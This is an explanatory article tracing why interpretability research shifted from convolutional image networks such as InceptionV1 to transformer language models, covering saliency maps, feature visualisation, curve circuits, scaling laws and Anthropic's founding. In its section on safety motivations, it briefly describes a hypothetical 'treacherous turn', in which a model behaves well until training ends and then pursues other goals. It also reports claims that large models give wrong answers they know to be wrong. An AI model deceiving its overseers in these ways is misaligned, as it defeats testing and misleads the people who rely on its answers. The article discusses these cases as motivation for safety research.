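# Why interpretability research moved from convolutional networks to transformer language models

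## What changed when interpretability turned from image networks to language models?

Interpretability research tries to explain what a trained neural network has learned and how it produces its outputs. Before 2021, some of its most detailed work concerned convolutional networks, which then dominated image recognition. In 2021 Chris Olah, who had led much of that work, and new colleagues began analyzing the inner workings of transformers, the networks behind language models such as GPT-3, and much of the field followed. The move changed both the kind of computation researchers studied and the networks' input, which went from images to text.

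### Weights, neurons and convolution

A neural network is a long calculation whose constants, called weights, come from training. Its input is a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph. The calculation passes through a series of layers, each of which computes new numbers from those in the layer before. A single unit of a layer is called a neuron. It multiplies each number it receives by a weight and adds up the products, and in many networks it then replaces a negative total with zero, a step called ReLU. The result is the neuron's activation for that input. Activations differ from one input to the next, even though the weights stay fixed once training ends.

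A network's weights start out random. Over many examples, the training algorithm compares the network's output with the right answer and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, that designers specify how a model learns but not what it learns. Researchers have something to investigate because a trained network can label photographs well even though no one has written down, or knows, the procedure it uses.

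A convolutional network slides the same small set of weights, a filter, over every position of the image. Take a filter of three by three weights and a strip of image three pixels high and six wide, black (0) on the left and bright (9) on the right:

```
pixels             filter
0 0 0 9 9 9        -1  0  1
0 0 0 9 9 9        -1  0  1
0 0 0 9 9 9        -1  0  1
```

When the filter covers the first three columns, every pixel is 0, so the sum is 0. One step to the right, the filter's last column covers bright pixels and contributes 3 × 9 = 27, while its first column still covers black ones. The next step also gives 27, because the middle weights are zero and the first column is still on black pixels. At the last position every pixel is bright, and the two outer columns cancel: 27 − 27 = 0. The four activations are therefore 0, 27, 27, 0. They are large where dark changes to bright and zero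 where the brightness is uniform, whatever its level. If the bright half were on the left, the filter would produce −27 at the edge, and ReLU would turn that into 0, so this neuron detects only vertical edges with the bright side on the right.

One filter applied across all positions counts as one neuron, with a separate activation at each. A layer has many such neurons, and the next layer's filters do the same arithmetic on these neurons' activations instead of on pixels. This lets a network build shape detectors from edge detectors, and object detectors from shape detectors.

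### How a transformer language model predicts the next token

A language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Tokens are words or parts of words from a fixed vocabulary. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) analyzes small models with a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. The division into tokens can be odd. For example, the name "Ralph" is often a single token after a space but two tokens, "R" and "alph", without one.

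Suppose a text has mentioned Israel and its latest token is "K", the beginning of some word. The model first looks up a list of numbers for each token, called its embedding. The list has hundreds of entries in a small model and can have tens of thousands in a large one. If the model predicted the next token directly from the embedding of "K", it could at best reproduce how often each token follows "K" in general. That is sometimes enough, as when "Obama" follows "Barack", but here the mention of Israel would have no effect because nothing has carried that information to the position where the model makes its prediction.

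Attention layers carry information from earlier positions in the text to later ones. Each layer contains several attention heads, which work in parallel. For each position, a head computes a score for that position and every earlier one, converts the scores into shares that add up to one, and copies information from each position in proportion to its share. At "K", a head may put most of its attention on "Israel" and use the information it copies from there to raise the probability of "nes", as in "Knesset", the name of Israel's parliament. Elhage and colleagues found this pattern in the weights of a model with a single attention layer.

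The head adds its result to the embedding rather than overwriting it, and every later layer adds its own result to the sum. If the embedding of "K" were (1, 0, 2) and the attention layer produced (0, 3, 0), the next layer would receive (1, 3, 2). The model keeps this running sum, called the residual stream, at each position, and layers pass information to one another only through it.

An MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer follows attention. It consists of the ordinary neurons described above, processes each position separately, and also adds its output to the residual stream. An MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has entries, and the MLP layers hold about two thirds of all weights in a standard transformer. GPT-3 has 96 layers, each with an attention part and an MLP part.

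At the end, the model converts the residual stream at the last position into one score for each token in the vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities. If the vocabulary had only three tokens, scores of 2, 1 and 0 would become probabilities of 67, 24 and 9 per cent. A program picks a token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again. It repeats these steps to generate whole paragraphs.

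Convolutional networks and transformers differ most in how they combine information from different places in the input. In the edge example, the filter combined each pixel with its immediate neighbours in the same proportions for every image, because its trained weights fixed those proportions. An attention head's trained weights fix only how it computes its scores, and where it copies from depends on the text. It might copy from "Israel" in one document and from some other word 300 tokens back in the next. Elhage and colleagues wrote that attention heads were unlike anything in convolutional networks and needed a new approach.

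### Features and circuits

Interpretability researchers want to know what a network has learned that makes it behave as it does. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch that looks for the answer in the network's weights and activations. Nanda, in *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary*, compares it to recovering readable source code from a compiled program. The wider field has never agreed on what counts as an explanation. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) quotes the machine-learning researcher Ian Goodfellow as saying, "For interpretability, I don't think we even have the right definitions."

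Two working concepts have nevertheless held up well enough to be used for language models too. The first is the feature, a property of the input that the network represents in its activations, such as "this part of the image contains a curve". InceptionV1 (also called GoogLeNet), an image classifier from 2014, has a family of neurons that respond to curves with a radius of around 60 pixels, each neuron to a different orientation. In an image network a feature belongs to a patch of the picture, and in a language model it belongs to a token. Nanda's example is "this token is the final token in the phrase 'Eiffel Tower'". Nanda concedes that the notion is fuzzy, but people normally reserve it for properties that the network actually represents, as opposed to any property a human might notice in the input. Olah and colleagues defined a feature as a direction, meaning a weighted combination of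 the neurons in a layer, so a feature doesn't have to match a single neuron, although that is the simplest case.

A circuit is a set of features and the weights that connect them to carry out some computation. For example, InceptionV1 contains a neuron that detects cars. Its weights connect it to wheel and window detectors in the preceding layers, and they favour wheels at the bottom of the filter and windows at the top. The arithmetic is the same as in the edge filter, but with detectors of car parts in place of pixels. In a transformer, the parts of a circuit may also be whole components, such as attention heads.

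Olah and colleagues stressed that claims about circuits can be tested and found false. Someone who understands the car circuit correctly should be able to predict how the car neuron will respond to a change in the weights from the wheel detectors, and can then make the change to check. Making claims testable in this way narrows their scope. A tested claim about a dozen neurons falls far short of explaining why the network labels a given photograph as it does.

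### The move, 2020 to 2021

*Zoom In* appeared on 10 March 2020 as the first article of the Circuits thread in Distill, an online journal that Olah had co-founded. Its six authors all worked at OpenAI. The thread was a series of short articles with a chat channel open to anyone. Its organisers wanted to work out what each neuron in InceptionV1 did and how it connected to the others. The network has around 10,000 neurons, which they thought a group could manage. Articles appeared until April 2021 and described, among other things, the neurons of the first five layers and a curve-detecting algorithm that the researchers rebuilt by hand.

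By then Olah had left OpenAI. On 29 December OpenAI (2020) announced the departure of Dario Amodei, its vice-president of research, who was planning a new project with "a handful of OpenAI colleagues". Commenters in *Dario Amodei leaves OpenAI*, a thread on the web forum LessWrong, reported that Olah had announced on Twitter that he was leaving too. The new project became the AI company Anthropic, which Olah co-founded.

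Distill had gone on hiatus, so Anthropic published the paper by Elhage and colleagues on its own website, the *Transformer Circuits Thread*, on 22 December 2021. The site was modelled on the Distill thread and gives the question behind the work as "Can we reverse engineer transformer language models into human-understandable computer programs?" In this first paper, Elhage and colleagues attempted this only for toy models with at most two layers and no MLP layers.

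The author lists only partly support the common description of these events as one group changing its subject. *Zoom In* has six authors and the 2021 paper has 25, but only Olah is on both lists. The LessWrong thread lists nine of those 25, including Olah and Amodei, as leaving OpenAI around that time, and OpenAI credits Amodei with helping to build GPT-2 and GPT-3. So the programme and its vocabulary passed from image networks to language models largely through Olah, who joined colleagues with experience of building language models.

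### A change of data and a change of architecture

When this line of research moved from InceptionV1 to a transformer language model, the data changed from images to text, and the architecture, or how the network's parts fit together, changed from convolution to attention. These changes happened at the same time, but neither requires the other.

Researchers had studied networks that process text without attention well before 2021. Barez and colleagues recount how, in 2015 and 2016, Andrej Karpathy, Jiwei Li and others inspected neurons in recurrent networks, which process text one piece at a time and carry information about earlier pieces from each step to the next. Some of those neurons tracked quotation marks, brackets or the length of the current line. Conversely, vision transformers apply attention to images, which they cut into square patches and process much as a language model processes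 tokens.

These in-between cases help explain why a method that worked on InceptionV1 might fail on a language model. Some methods depend on adjusting an image by tiny amounts, which can't be done to text because tokens are discrete. This problem affects recurrent language models as well as transformers. Describing attention heads requires new mathematics because of the architecture, so the same need would arise for a vision transformer.

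Other differences are harder to attribute to either the data or the architecture. Nanda thinks individual neurons mostly correspond to features in InceptionV1, but that this seems "at best only slightly true" in transformers. Text may require more features than images do, or something about the transformer architecture may make neurons less likely to correspond to individual features. Comparing InceptionV1 with a language model can't show which explanation is right, because the two models differ in both data and architecture.

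The change in architecture was only partial, because some convolutional image networks, called residual networks or ResNets, also add each layer's output to a running sum. Elhage and colleagues call ResNets the most similar architecture in widespread use, but note that they apply non-linear steps such as ReLU to the sum or whenever a layer reads from it, while the transformer's residual stream is purely additive.

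Size is a further complication. A transformer with 96 layers and a residual stream of 10,000 entries would have nearly four million MLP neurons, compared with about 10,000 in InceptionV1. That is too many to examine one at a time, whatever the data. But either kind of network can be large or small, and the toy models in the 2021 paper were deliberately small.

In 2021, it was unclear how much of the work on image networks would carry over to language models. Olah and colleagues had speculated in *Zoom In* that analogous features and circuits form across different models and tasks, but they described their evidence as anecdotal. They had found a few simple features, such as curve detectors, in several image classifiers. All of these were convolutional, so the evidence did not show which findings would survive a change of data or architecture, let alone both.

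## What had researchers understood about convolutional networks by 2021?

Before 2021, most researchers who studied image networks explained a network's answer by finding which pixels of the photograph had led to it. They usually presented the result as a saliency map, a picture the size of the photograph in which brighter pixels mattered more. Olah's group wanted to know what the network computes from those pixels, and began studying this while other researchers were finding faults in saliency maps.

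### Saliency maps and the randomisation test

An image classifier computes a score for every label it can give. The simplest saliency map shows, for each pixel, how much one of these scores would change if that pixel became slightly brighter. These values are the score's gradient. Gradient maps tend to look speckled, so researchers devised methods that gave cleaner pictures. One multiplies each pixel's gradient by the pixel's own value. Another, guided backpropagation, follows the same backward calculation as the gradient but also sets negative values to zero at every ReLU. GradCAM uses the gradient with respect to the last convolutional layer's activations, so it highlights broad regions instead of single pixels.

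Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) pointed out in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that an edge detector, which involves no training and no network, produces outlines strikingly similar to saliency maps. A crisp outline of a bird therefore does not show that a map explains why a network answered "bird". To test whether the maps depended on what a network had learned, the researchers replaced its trained weights with random ones, one layer or block at a time from output to input, and recomputed the maps after each step. By the end the network had lost everything it had learned, so a map that still looked the same could not have been explaining any of it.

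When researchers randomized a network's weights, its gradient and GradCAM maps changed, but its guided backpropagation maps hardly did, even when every weight was random. Gradient-times-input maps fell in between, still showing the outline of the bird in the image after several blocks of weights had been randomized.

A network with two pixels and two weights shows how an outline can survive in a saliency map when the weights change. If the score is 3 times the first pixel minus 2 times the second, and the input is (0, 5), the gradient is (3, −2) and gradient times input is (0, −10). If the weights change to −1 and 4, the gradient becomes (−1, 4) and gradient times input becomes (0, 20). The dark pixel still gets zero and the bright one still stands out, because the pattern comes from the input. The sign flips, but many saliency maps hide this by showing only absolute values.

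*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) criticized this test, arguing that its outcome depends on the task. When a photograph contains a single object, a method may highlight that object whatever the weights are, because there is little else to highlight. The paper therefore used images with two objects, only one of which determined the correct label. On these images, guided backpropagation highlighted the object that mattered, and its maps for a trained network looked clearly different from those for one with random weights. So the method does respond to what a network has learned, at least on some tasks. The paper also acknowledges the more basic problem that nobody knows what the correct saliency map for a photograph would be.

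Even a correct saliency map might show only that the answer "dog" depended on the pixels around the snout, not how the network gets from those pixels to "dog". According to *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024), a history of the term "mechanistic interpretability", Olah coined it to distinguish the study of circuits from saliency methods. The term entered public use with the Circuits thread in 2020, when, by their account, machine learning mostly meant image classification and interpretability mostly meant saliency. Some researchers now apply it to any study of a model's internals.

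### How to find out what a neuron detects

*An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, Olah's slides for a 2020 talk, splits the reverse engineering of a network into two steps: understand all the neurons, then understand the weights between them. Researchers had long read the weights of the first layer, which multiply the red, green and blue values of pixels. Deeper in the network, the neurons have to come first because a weight of 0.8 between two neurons means little until someone knows what both detect. In the 2021 80,000 Hours interview *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*, Olah compared neurons to the variables in a computer program and weights to its instructions.

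The obvious way to study a neuron is to run many photographs through the network and look at those that activate it most, but this can mislead. For example, one neuron in InceptionV1 responds to photographs of dogs' heads, but the photographs alone can't show whether it detects heads, snouts or a kind of fur that grows only on heads.

Feature visualisation gets around this by making an image specifically for the neuron. It uses the same kind of gradient as a saliency map, but takes the gradient of the neuron's activation and then acts on it. Starting from random noise, a program computes how a small change in each pixel would affect the activation, shifts every pixel a little in the direction that raises it, and repeats:

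```
new image = old image + step size × gradient of the activation
```

For example, the edge filter from the previous section has weights of −1 in its left column, 0 in the middle and 1 on the right. If the program starts with a uniform grey patch in which all nine pixels are 5, the activation is 0. The gradient for each pixel equals its weight, so after four steps of size 1 the columns have values of 1, 5 and 9, and the activation is 3 × 9 − 3 × 1 = 24. The patch now shows a change from dark to bright, which is what the filter detects. In a deep network the gradient changes as the image does, so the program has to recompute it at every step.

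Everything in the final image is there because it raised the activation. For the dog neuron, the method produced a snout, eyes and fur arranged roughly as in a head, which suggests that the neuron doesn't detect only one of them. Olah's group also used these images as names for neurons, since a picture of a car is easier to remember than "mixed4c:447".

Plain optimisation tends to produce noise that activates the neuron strongly but means nothing to a person. Researchers therefore add regularisation, which steers the process towards readable images. They may subtract a penalty for abrupt differences between neighbouring pixels, or shift the image slightly at random before each step so that only patterns that survive the shift build up. The resulting image therefore depends partly on what the researchers chose to encourage.

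With both photographs and optimised images, a person has to judge what a neuron detects. In 2017 David Bau and colleagues published Network Dissection, which replaces that judgement with a score. They started with images in which people had marked the pixels belonging to many concepts, such as objects, materials and colours. For each neuron, they found the regions where its activation was unusually high and measured their overlap with the marked regions. Suppose a neuron's active regions cover 100 pixels, the regions marked "wheel" cover 140, and 60 pixels belong to both. Together they cover 100 + 140 − 60 = 180 pixels, so the neuron scores 60/180, or 0.33, for "wheel". If no other concept scores higher and the score clears a set threshold, the neuron counts as a wheel detector.

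The scoring is automatic, so it can cover a whole network, but it can find only concepts that someone thought to label. Olah and colleagues found neurons in InceptionV1 that respond when one side of an area contains fine detail and the other side is smooth. These high-low frequency detectors puzzled the researchers at first. The detectors seem to help the network find the edge of an object in front of a blurred background, and someone listing concepts in advance probably wouldn't have included them.

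### The three claims of the Circuits thread

*Zoom In* organised this kind of work around three claims. First, features are the basic units of a neural network, and people can study and understand them rigorously. Second, people can study circuits just as rigorously. Third, features and circuits recur across networks and tasks, which the paper calls universality. Olah and colleagues called all three claims speculative and compared them to three claims the biologist Theodor Schwann made about cells in 1839, one of which turned out to be badly wrong.

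The claim about features was already controversial. Sceptics thought image networks relied mostly on texture and local patterns, or that the neurons people could interpret mattered less than the others. Olah could reply that by the time of the 2020 talk the group understood about 3,000 of InceptionV1's roughly 10,000 neurons "quite well", including about 80 per cent of those in the early layers. That count depends on the group's own judgement of what counts as understanding a neuron.

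Universality, the claim that different networks learn the same features and circuits, had the least support. Only a few features, including curve detectors and high-low frequency detectors, were known to recur. These also appeared in networks trained on pictures of places instead of ImageNet, the large photograph collection used to train InceptionV1. It was much less certain whether whole circuits recurred. If each network worked in its own way, researchers would have to start again with every new one.

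### A car detector made of wheels and windows

The car neuron from the previous section shows how to read a circuit from weights, because what matters is where in its filter each weight sits. A simplified version with invented numbers has only a top half and a bottom half:

| Input to the car neuron | Weight in the top half | Weight in the bottom half |
|---|---|---|
| Window detector | 2 | −1 |
| Wheel detector | −1 | 2 |

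In a photograph of a car, the window detector is active in the top half and the wheel detector in the bottom half. If both activations are 3, the car neuron's total is 2 × 3 + 2 × 3 = 12. If the photograph is upside down, the total is −3 − 3 = −6, which ReLU changes to 0. A pile of loose wheels that fills both halves gives −3 + 6 = 3, a weak response. So the neuron detects windows above wheels, an arrangement determined by its weights.

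This interpretation assumes that the window and wheel detectors really detect windows and wheels. Every explanation of a circuit depends on earlier claims like these about features, so the group chose one simple kind of feature and tested it at length.

### Curve detectors and the evidence for them

Researchers had studied InceptionV1's curve detectors, a family of ten neurons in an early layer. These neurons get much of their input from simpler curve detectors in the previous layer, through five-by-five grids of weights. When an earlier and a later neuron respond most strongly to the same orientation, the large positive weights in the grid connecting them form a curve. The later neuron therefore responds to short pieces of curve that have the right orientation at each point along an arc. Earlier neurons that respond most strongly to the opposite orientation have negative weights and reduce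 the later neuron's activation.

Olah and colleagues gave seven arguments that certain neurons in a convolutional network detect curves. Feature visualisations of the neurons show curves, as do most of the photographs that activate them most. The neurons respond to drawn curves but not strongly to straight lines or sharp corners. As a photograph is gradually rotated, one neuron's activation falls and the activation of the neuron for the next orientation rises. The other three arguments concern the neurons' connections. The weights leading into the neurons implement a method for detecting curves, later neurons use the output to detect shapes such as circles and spirals, and people can rebuild the detectors by setting the weights by hand.

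Such evidence concentrates on the strongest activations, so it could miss a neuron's weaker responses to things quite different from curves. In *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) checked for this by taking images from across one neuron's whole range of activations. Nick Cammarata sorted more than 800 of them by hand, without seeing the activations, according to whether they contained a matching curve, an imperfect one, one of a very different orientation or none. The groups separated cleanly by activation, and nearly all the images with the strongest activations contained curves.

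Weak activations were harder to interpret. The neuron is active in only 11 per cent of cases, usually weakly, and Cammarata could see no curve in many of these weak cases. When the researchers weighted each image by its contribution to the neuron's total output, curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55 per cent. They attributed the rest to noisy images and labelling mistakes, and they found faint curves that Cammarata had missed. But a sceptic could fairly object that this explanation assumes the neuron is a curve detector.

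Drawn curves allowed better-controlled tests. Some simple drawings raised a neuron's activation to 24 standard deviations above its average, and changes in colour or brightness made little difference. But *Curve Detectors* reports that tiny changes in a curve's orientation or radius could shift the activation by several standard deviations. The ten neurons also left gaps in the range of orientations, and neurons that respond to two orientations helped fill some of them. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) describes how a later method found additional curve detectors that no single neuron had revealed.

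The most demanding test was to rebuild the circuit, because a merely plausible account of the neurons would probably not have produced weights that work. In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) wrote a small program to fill in the weights of an empty network according to their understanding of the algorithm, covering hundreds of neurons in five layers. On drawn curves of many radii and orientations, the hand-written neurons behaved approximately like the trained ones, though they handled varied colours and textures less well. Olah told 80,000 Hours that hand-written weights can also replace the part of the original network that they reproduce.

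The curve circuit lies far from the network's final answer, so it explains little about why a photograph gets a particular label. A circuit for dogs' heads comes closer. It has one pathway for heads facing left and another for heads facing right. The pathways suppress each other, and a later neuron responds to either. Olah reported that when the researchers removed a detector for right-facing heads and necks, the network began to misclassify animals that faced right, as the account of these few neurons predicted.

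### Neurons in CLIP that respond to words and things

In March 2021 Gabriel Goh and colleagues described a different kind of neuron in CLIP, an OpenAI model that had learned to match images with captions. One neuron responds to the colour yellow and to a picture of the written word "yellow". Olah told 80,000 Hours that it also responds to the words "lemon" and "banana". Another responds to photographs of Spider-Man, drawings of him and his written name. Goh and colleagues called these multimodal neurons. Other multimodal neurons respond to seasons, emotions or regions of the world.

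CLIP's early layers contained many of the same features as other image networks, which Olah took as further evidence for universality. The abstract neurons appeared only towards the end of the network, and the group had seen nothing like them in InceptionV1. These neurons also explained why written words could mislead CLIP. It correctly classified an apple as a Granny Smith, but classified it as an iPod with near certainty after the researchers taped a piece of paper with the word "iPod" to it.

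Single neurons didn't account for everything CLIP could do. It could often recognise that a photograph was taken in San Francisco, but Goh and colleagues found no San Francisco neuron, nor any simple combination of neurons for it, such as "California" plus "city".

### Doubts about feature visualisation

Much of this work relied on feature visualisation, but until 2020 nobody had measured whether the images it produces helped people predict what neurons inside a network do. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues tested this on InceptionV1 in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (2020). In each trial, a participant saw reference images that activated one neuron very strongly and others that activated it very little. The participant had to choose which of two new photographs activated the neuron strongly, so guessing would be right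 50 per cent of the time. The reference images were either feature visualisations or ordinary photographs, which the researchers had included only as a baseline.

| Reference images | Correct with photographs | Correct with feature visualisations |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment (10 people): nine strong and nine weak | 92% | 82% |
| Second experiment (23 people): nine strong and nine weak | 91% | 72% |
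| Second experiment: one strong only | 73% | about 65% |

Feature visualisations helped participants, but photographs helped them more. In the first experiment, participants who saw photographs were also more confident and reached correct answers 3.7 seconds faster on average. Experts in convolutional networks did no better than other people. Results were much the same for random neurons and for neurons that earlier researchers had singled out as easy to interpret, so the advantage of photographs wasn't due to a bad choice of neurons.

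The task may have favoured photographs because participants had to make predictions about photographs, but Borowski and colleagues reply that people want explanations of how a network treats natural images anyway. Their test also used only the extremes of each neuron's range, which are easier to predict than the far more common moderate activations. It therefore gives little support for relying on feature visualisation alone. The case for curve detectors is stronger because it also uses evidence from photographs, drawings and the network's weights.

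### Mixed neurons and the problem of size

Some neurons were hard to interpret with any of these methods because they responded to several unrelated things. The best-known example in InceptionV1 is a neuron that responds to cats' faces, cats' legs and the fronts of cars. Such polysemantic neurons also make weights hard to interpret. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible relationships. Olah and colleagues considered polysemantic neurons a major obstacle to the whole programme.

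A circuit in InceptionV1 suggested why some neurons respond to several unrelated things. InceptionV1 has a neuron that detects cars and little else, but in the next layer the network spreads the car feature over several neurons that mainly detect dogs. The researchers suspected that a network can store more features than it has neurons by sharing neurons among things that rarely appear together, and they called this superposition.

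Size was the other obstacle. The researchers expected the curve detectors to take a week, but they took months. In the 2021 interview with 80,000 Hours, Olah said that the largest circuit anyone in the project had carefully understood had about 50,000 parameters, roughly the number of weights in the curve circuit. The largest language models already had hundreds of billions, at least two million times as many. Olah had written in the 2020 slides that no one fully understood any non-trivial network, even an image network.

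Olah was still optimistic that the approach could scale. Networks contain repeated structures. The ten curve detectors, for example, are close to rotated copies of one another, so understanding one largely explains the rest. Society might also pay for a great deal of human labour to inspect a network if the stakes were high enough. And small circuits might turn out to belong to larger structures, as cells belong to tissues, and people could study those structures without tracing every weight.

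## Why did researchers move to transformer language models?

When researchers turned to language models, most of the neurons in InceptionV1, an image network, still had no explanation. Olah (2021), in *Interpretability*, part of a call for research proposals, set the long-term goal of completely reverse engineering a modern network, and thought an image classifier would be as suitable for this as a language model. The call went out in October, and in December Olah and his colleagues at Anthropic published their first paper on transformers.

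Olah and others gave some reasons for the move while it was happening, in 2021. Other explanations date from 2024 and 2025, when the importance of language models was well known, so they may make the reasons seem clearer than they were at the time.

### Bigger models kept getting better

OpenAI's GPT-3 appeared in 2020 and could learn new tasks from a few examples in its prompt. The same year, Jared Kaplan and others described scaling laws, which relate a language model's size to its loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next token. As Olah explained to 80,000 Hours, a graph of loss against size is a surprisingly straight line when both axes are logarithmic, so each tenfold increase in size multiplies the loss by the same factor. If that factor were 0.8, a model with a loss of 5 would improve to 4 at ten times the size and 3.2 at a hundred times. Researchers could extend the line to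 estimate the loss of a model that nobody had built yet.

The line describes only average performance. On some skills, such as certain kinds of arithmetic, small models fail and larger ones suddenly succeed beyond a certain size. Olah suggested that the smooth loss curve might be the sum of many small abilities, each improving abruptly at a different model size. Suppose there are a hundred such skills, and a model gains one each time it grows by 10 per cent. Its average score rises steadily, although no single skill improves gradually. Someone who looks only at the average can't tell which skill will come next or whether it will be dangerous.

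Olah saw sudden gains in arithmetic as a reason to look inside large models. He suspected that such a gain reflected a sudden change in some circuit, and he wanted to know whether researchers could detect these changes without choosing a skill to test in advance.

Some of this abruptness may come from how people score the skill. Suppose a test counts a five-digit answer as correct only if every digit is right. A model that gets each digit right half the time, independently of the others, will get about 3 per cent of the answers right. If it gets each digit right 90 per cent of the time, it will get about 59 per cent of the answers right. Gradual improvement on individual digits then looks like a sudden jump in arithmetic ability. But people still couldn't have predicted from the loss alone when the model would become useful for sums.

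Olah said in the interview that he had not worked on scaling laws himself and was passing on what he had learned from colleagues. His colleagues included Kaplan and Tom Brown, the lead author of the GPT-3 paper, who both joined Anthropic and co-wrote its first paper on transformers. Olah was working with people who expected language models to keep improving and had evidence for it.

This is a reason to study the largest and most capable models, whether or not they process text. In 2021, those were language models. Saphra and Wiegreffe wrote in 2024 that many researchers changed fields as excitement grew around GPT-3 and its successors. That timing is consistent with researchers following the most capable models, but it can't show why any particular researcher moved.

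### Harm that testing might miss

InceptionV1 can only choose from a fixed list of labels. A language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens can produce about 10^47 different ten-token replies, and nobody can check more than a tiny fraction of them. Elhage and colleagues gave this open-endedness as their reason for studying transformers. They wrote that developers and users routinely discover new capabilities, some harmful, even years after a large model's training has ended. They hoped that reverse engineering would help explain known safety problems, find new ones and perhaps anticipate those of future models.

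This was the premise of their paper rather than a result. The argument for it rests on a distinction Olah made in the call for proposals, between safety problems that people can anticipate and those they can't. If developers suspect that a model will give dangerous medical advice, they can ask it medical questions and train it to answer differently. They can't do this for a problem that nobody has thought of. Software engineers face the same difficulty, and deal with it partly by reading the code. A trained network has only its weights, but if researchers could translate them into an algorithm that people understand, someone might notice a problem without guessing at it first.

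Olah also considered a more extreme case, in which a model that understood how its developers were training it might behave well only until training ended and then pursue different goals. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had called this a "treacherous turn". Tests of such a model's behaviour before the turn would falsely reassure its developers.

Olah's best evidence that looking inside a network reveals unexpected problems came from CLIP, a model that matches images with captions. Researchers had found neurons in CLIP related to topics including religion, mental health, pregnancy and disability. One neuron related to LGBT people made the phrase "I feel accepted" more likely, and one related to Asian culture did the same for "I feel pressured". Most work on bias had concentrated on a few categories such as race and gender, so a standard test might well have missed these associations. But CLIP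 takes images as well as text, so half the credit for these findings belongs to research on image networks, and they support looking inside models in general more than they support a move to language.

Another of Olah's examples from 2021 does depend on language. He told 80,000 Hours that some of the largest language models would give wrong answers to questions they could demonstrably answer correctly. He first called this lying, then thought "bullshit" might be more accurate. For instance, a model might repeat a popular myth when a question is phrased casually but answer correctly when it is phrased like an exam question. Small models don't have this problem because they struggle to produce anything coherent, so their wrong answers probably just reflect a lack of knowledge.

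Olah mentioned this in conversation and didn't support it with measurements. It is still a good argument for studying large language models in particular, because it concerns a safety problem that researchers can't find in small models. Image classifiers also have little opportunity to show the problem, since they don't hold conversations in which they might mislead someone about what they know.

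### Keeping up with the largest models

If some problems appear only in the largest models, researchers need access to those models, and few had it in 2021. Olah estimated that safety researchers who worked on models built by others were one to three years behind. A team at a company that trained large models might be six months to a year behind if it was not closely involved in the training. Academic groups were furthest behind, and the gap was growing, because many had only a couple of GPUs. In 2021, a two-year lag would have meant studying GPT-2 instead of GPT-3.

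Besides money, a safety team needed engineers to build new tools, because large models didn't work with ordinary research software. The people who knew how to run the models were often busy training the next one. Outsiders usually had to wait until a model was finished and someone had prepared it for wider use.

Olah's answer was to train large models and study their safety in the same organisation. That was the plan for Anthropic, which had 17 employees at the time of the interview and described its aim as making large models reliable, interpretable and steerable. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Amodei recalls that the founders made interpretability central to the company and deliberately focused it on language models. But most of his essay argues for interpretability as things stood in 2025, so it is weaker evidence of what the founders were thinking four years earlier.

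Olah took seriously the objection that another company building large models might speed up the race it was worried about. He replied that other companies would build such models anyway, and that safety research on them might be far more effective than research on older ones. He also argued that even people who wanted to halt their development would need convincing evidence of danger, and could get it only by studying the models.

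There was also a business case. Olah thought the main obstacle to selling AI was shifting from what models could do to whether customers could trust them, and he hoped a company good at making models understandable and reliable could earn money from it. He thought Anthropic would most likely train large models and make them safe. A company with that plan has a practical reason to study the language models it expects to build rather than image classifiers.

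Olah was recruiting for Anthropic in the same interview, and described the lag of one to three years as "just my estimate". Still, the obstacles he listed are concrete enough to make some lag very likely. The first paper that came out of the move studied models with at most two layers, which are too small to mislead anyone and which a university group could have trained. Neither the need for access nor the example of false answers explains that choice. Elhage and colleagues started with small models because larger ones were too complicated, and expected to work their way up. The case for large models explains that eventual goal. The small models resembled GPT-3 in using the transformer architecture.

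### From the edge of machine learning to its centre

Researchers often study what their colleagues consider important, and for a long time that meant images. In the 2021 essay *Against Monodomainism*, Saphra noticed that people who worked on image classifiers said only that they worked in machine learning, while Saphra, who studied language models, said "machine learning and natural language processing". The difference implied that images were the normal case and language a special application.

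To test this impression, Saphra searched Google Scholar for papers from ICML, a major machine-learning conference, and COLT, a conference on learning theory. Saphra looked for references to CVPR, a leading computer-vision conference, and to the conferences of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), where much language research appears. Saphra also searched for the small standard datasets that researchers use to try out ideas.

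| Search | Papers on the language side | Papers on the image side |
|---|---|---|
| ICML 2020, citing ACL conferences or CVPR | 169 | 541 |
| COLT since 2017, citing ACL conferences or CVPR | 13 | 23 |
| ICML 2020, mentioning a small standard dataset | 16 (Wikitext or Penn Treebank) | 264 (MNIST) |

At ICML, papers that cited the vision conference outnumbered those that cited the language conferences by more than three to one. This is a rough measure because important language papers also appear at general machine-learning conferences, as GPT-3 did, and a search for ACL would miss references to them. The comparison of datasets avoids this problem and is even more lopsided, at more than sixteen to one. However, MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, is so convenient for quick experiments that many of those 264 papers may not have been about images in particular.

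The count concerns machine learning as a whole rather than interpretability, but it helps explain why interpretability researchers first chose image networks. A researcher who wanted to explain neural networks in general would naturally have started with the most prominent kind. The count also suggests why the rise of GPT-3 mattered so much. Once language models became the most prominent example of machine learning, the same reasoning would lead researchers to study them.

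The evidence for the reversal since 2020 comes from descriptions of the field rather than a repeat of Saphra's count. In *ML and NLP Research Highlights of 2021*, Ruder wrote that researchers had begun to consider large pre-trained models, which learn from a large body of general data before anyone adapts them to particular tasks, critical for machine learning. His examples came from vision and speech as well as language. The change is clearer in interpretability. In 2021, people were asking whether methods for convolutional networks would transfer to transformers. The 2026 survey by Barez and colleagues focuses mainly on transformers and lists as an open problem whether methods transfer beyond them.

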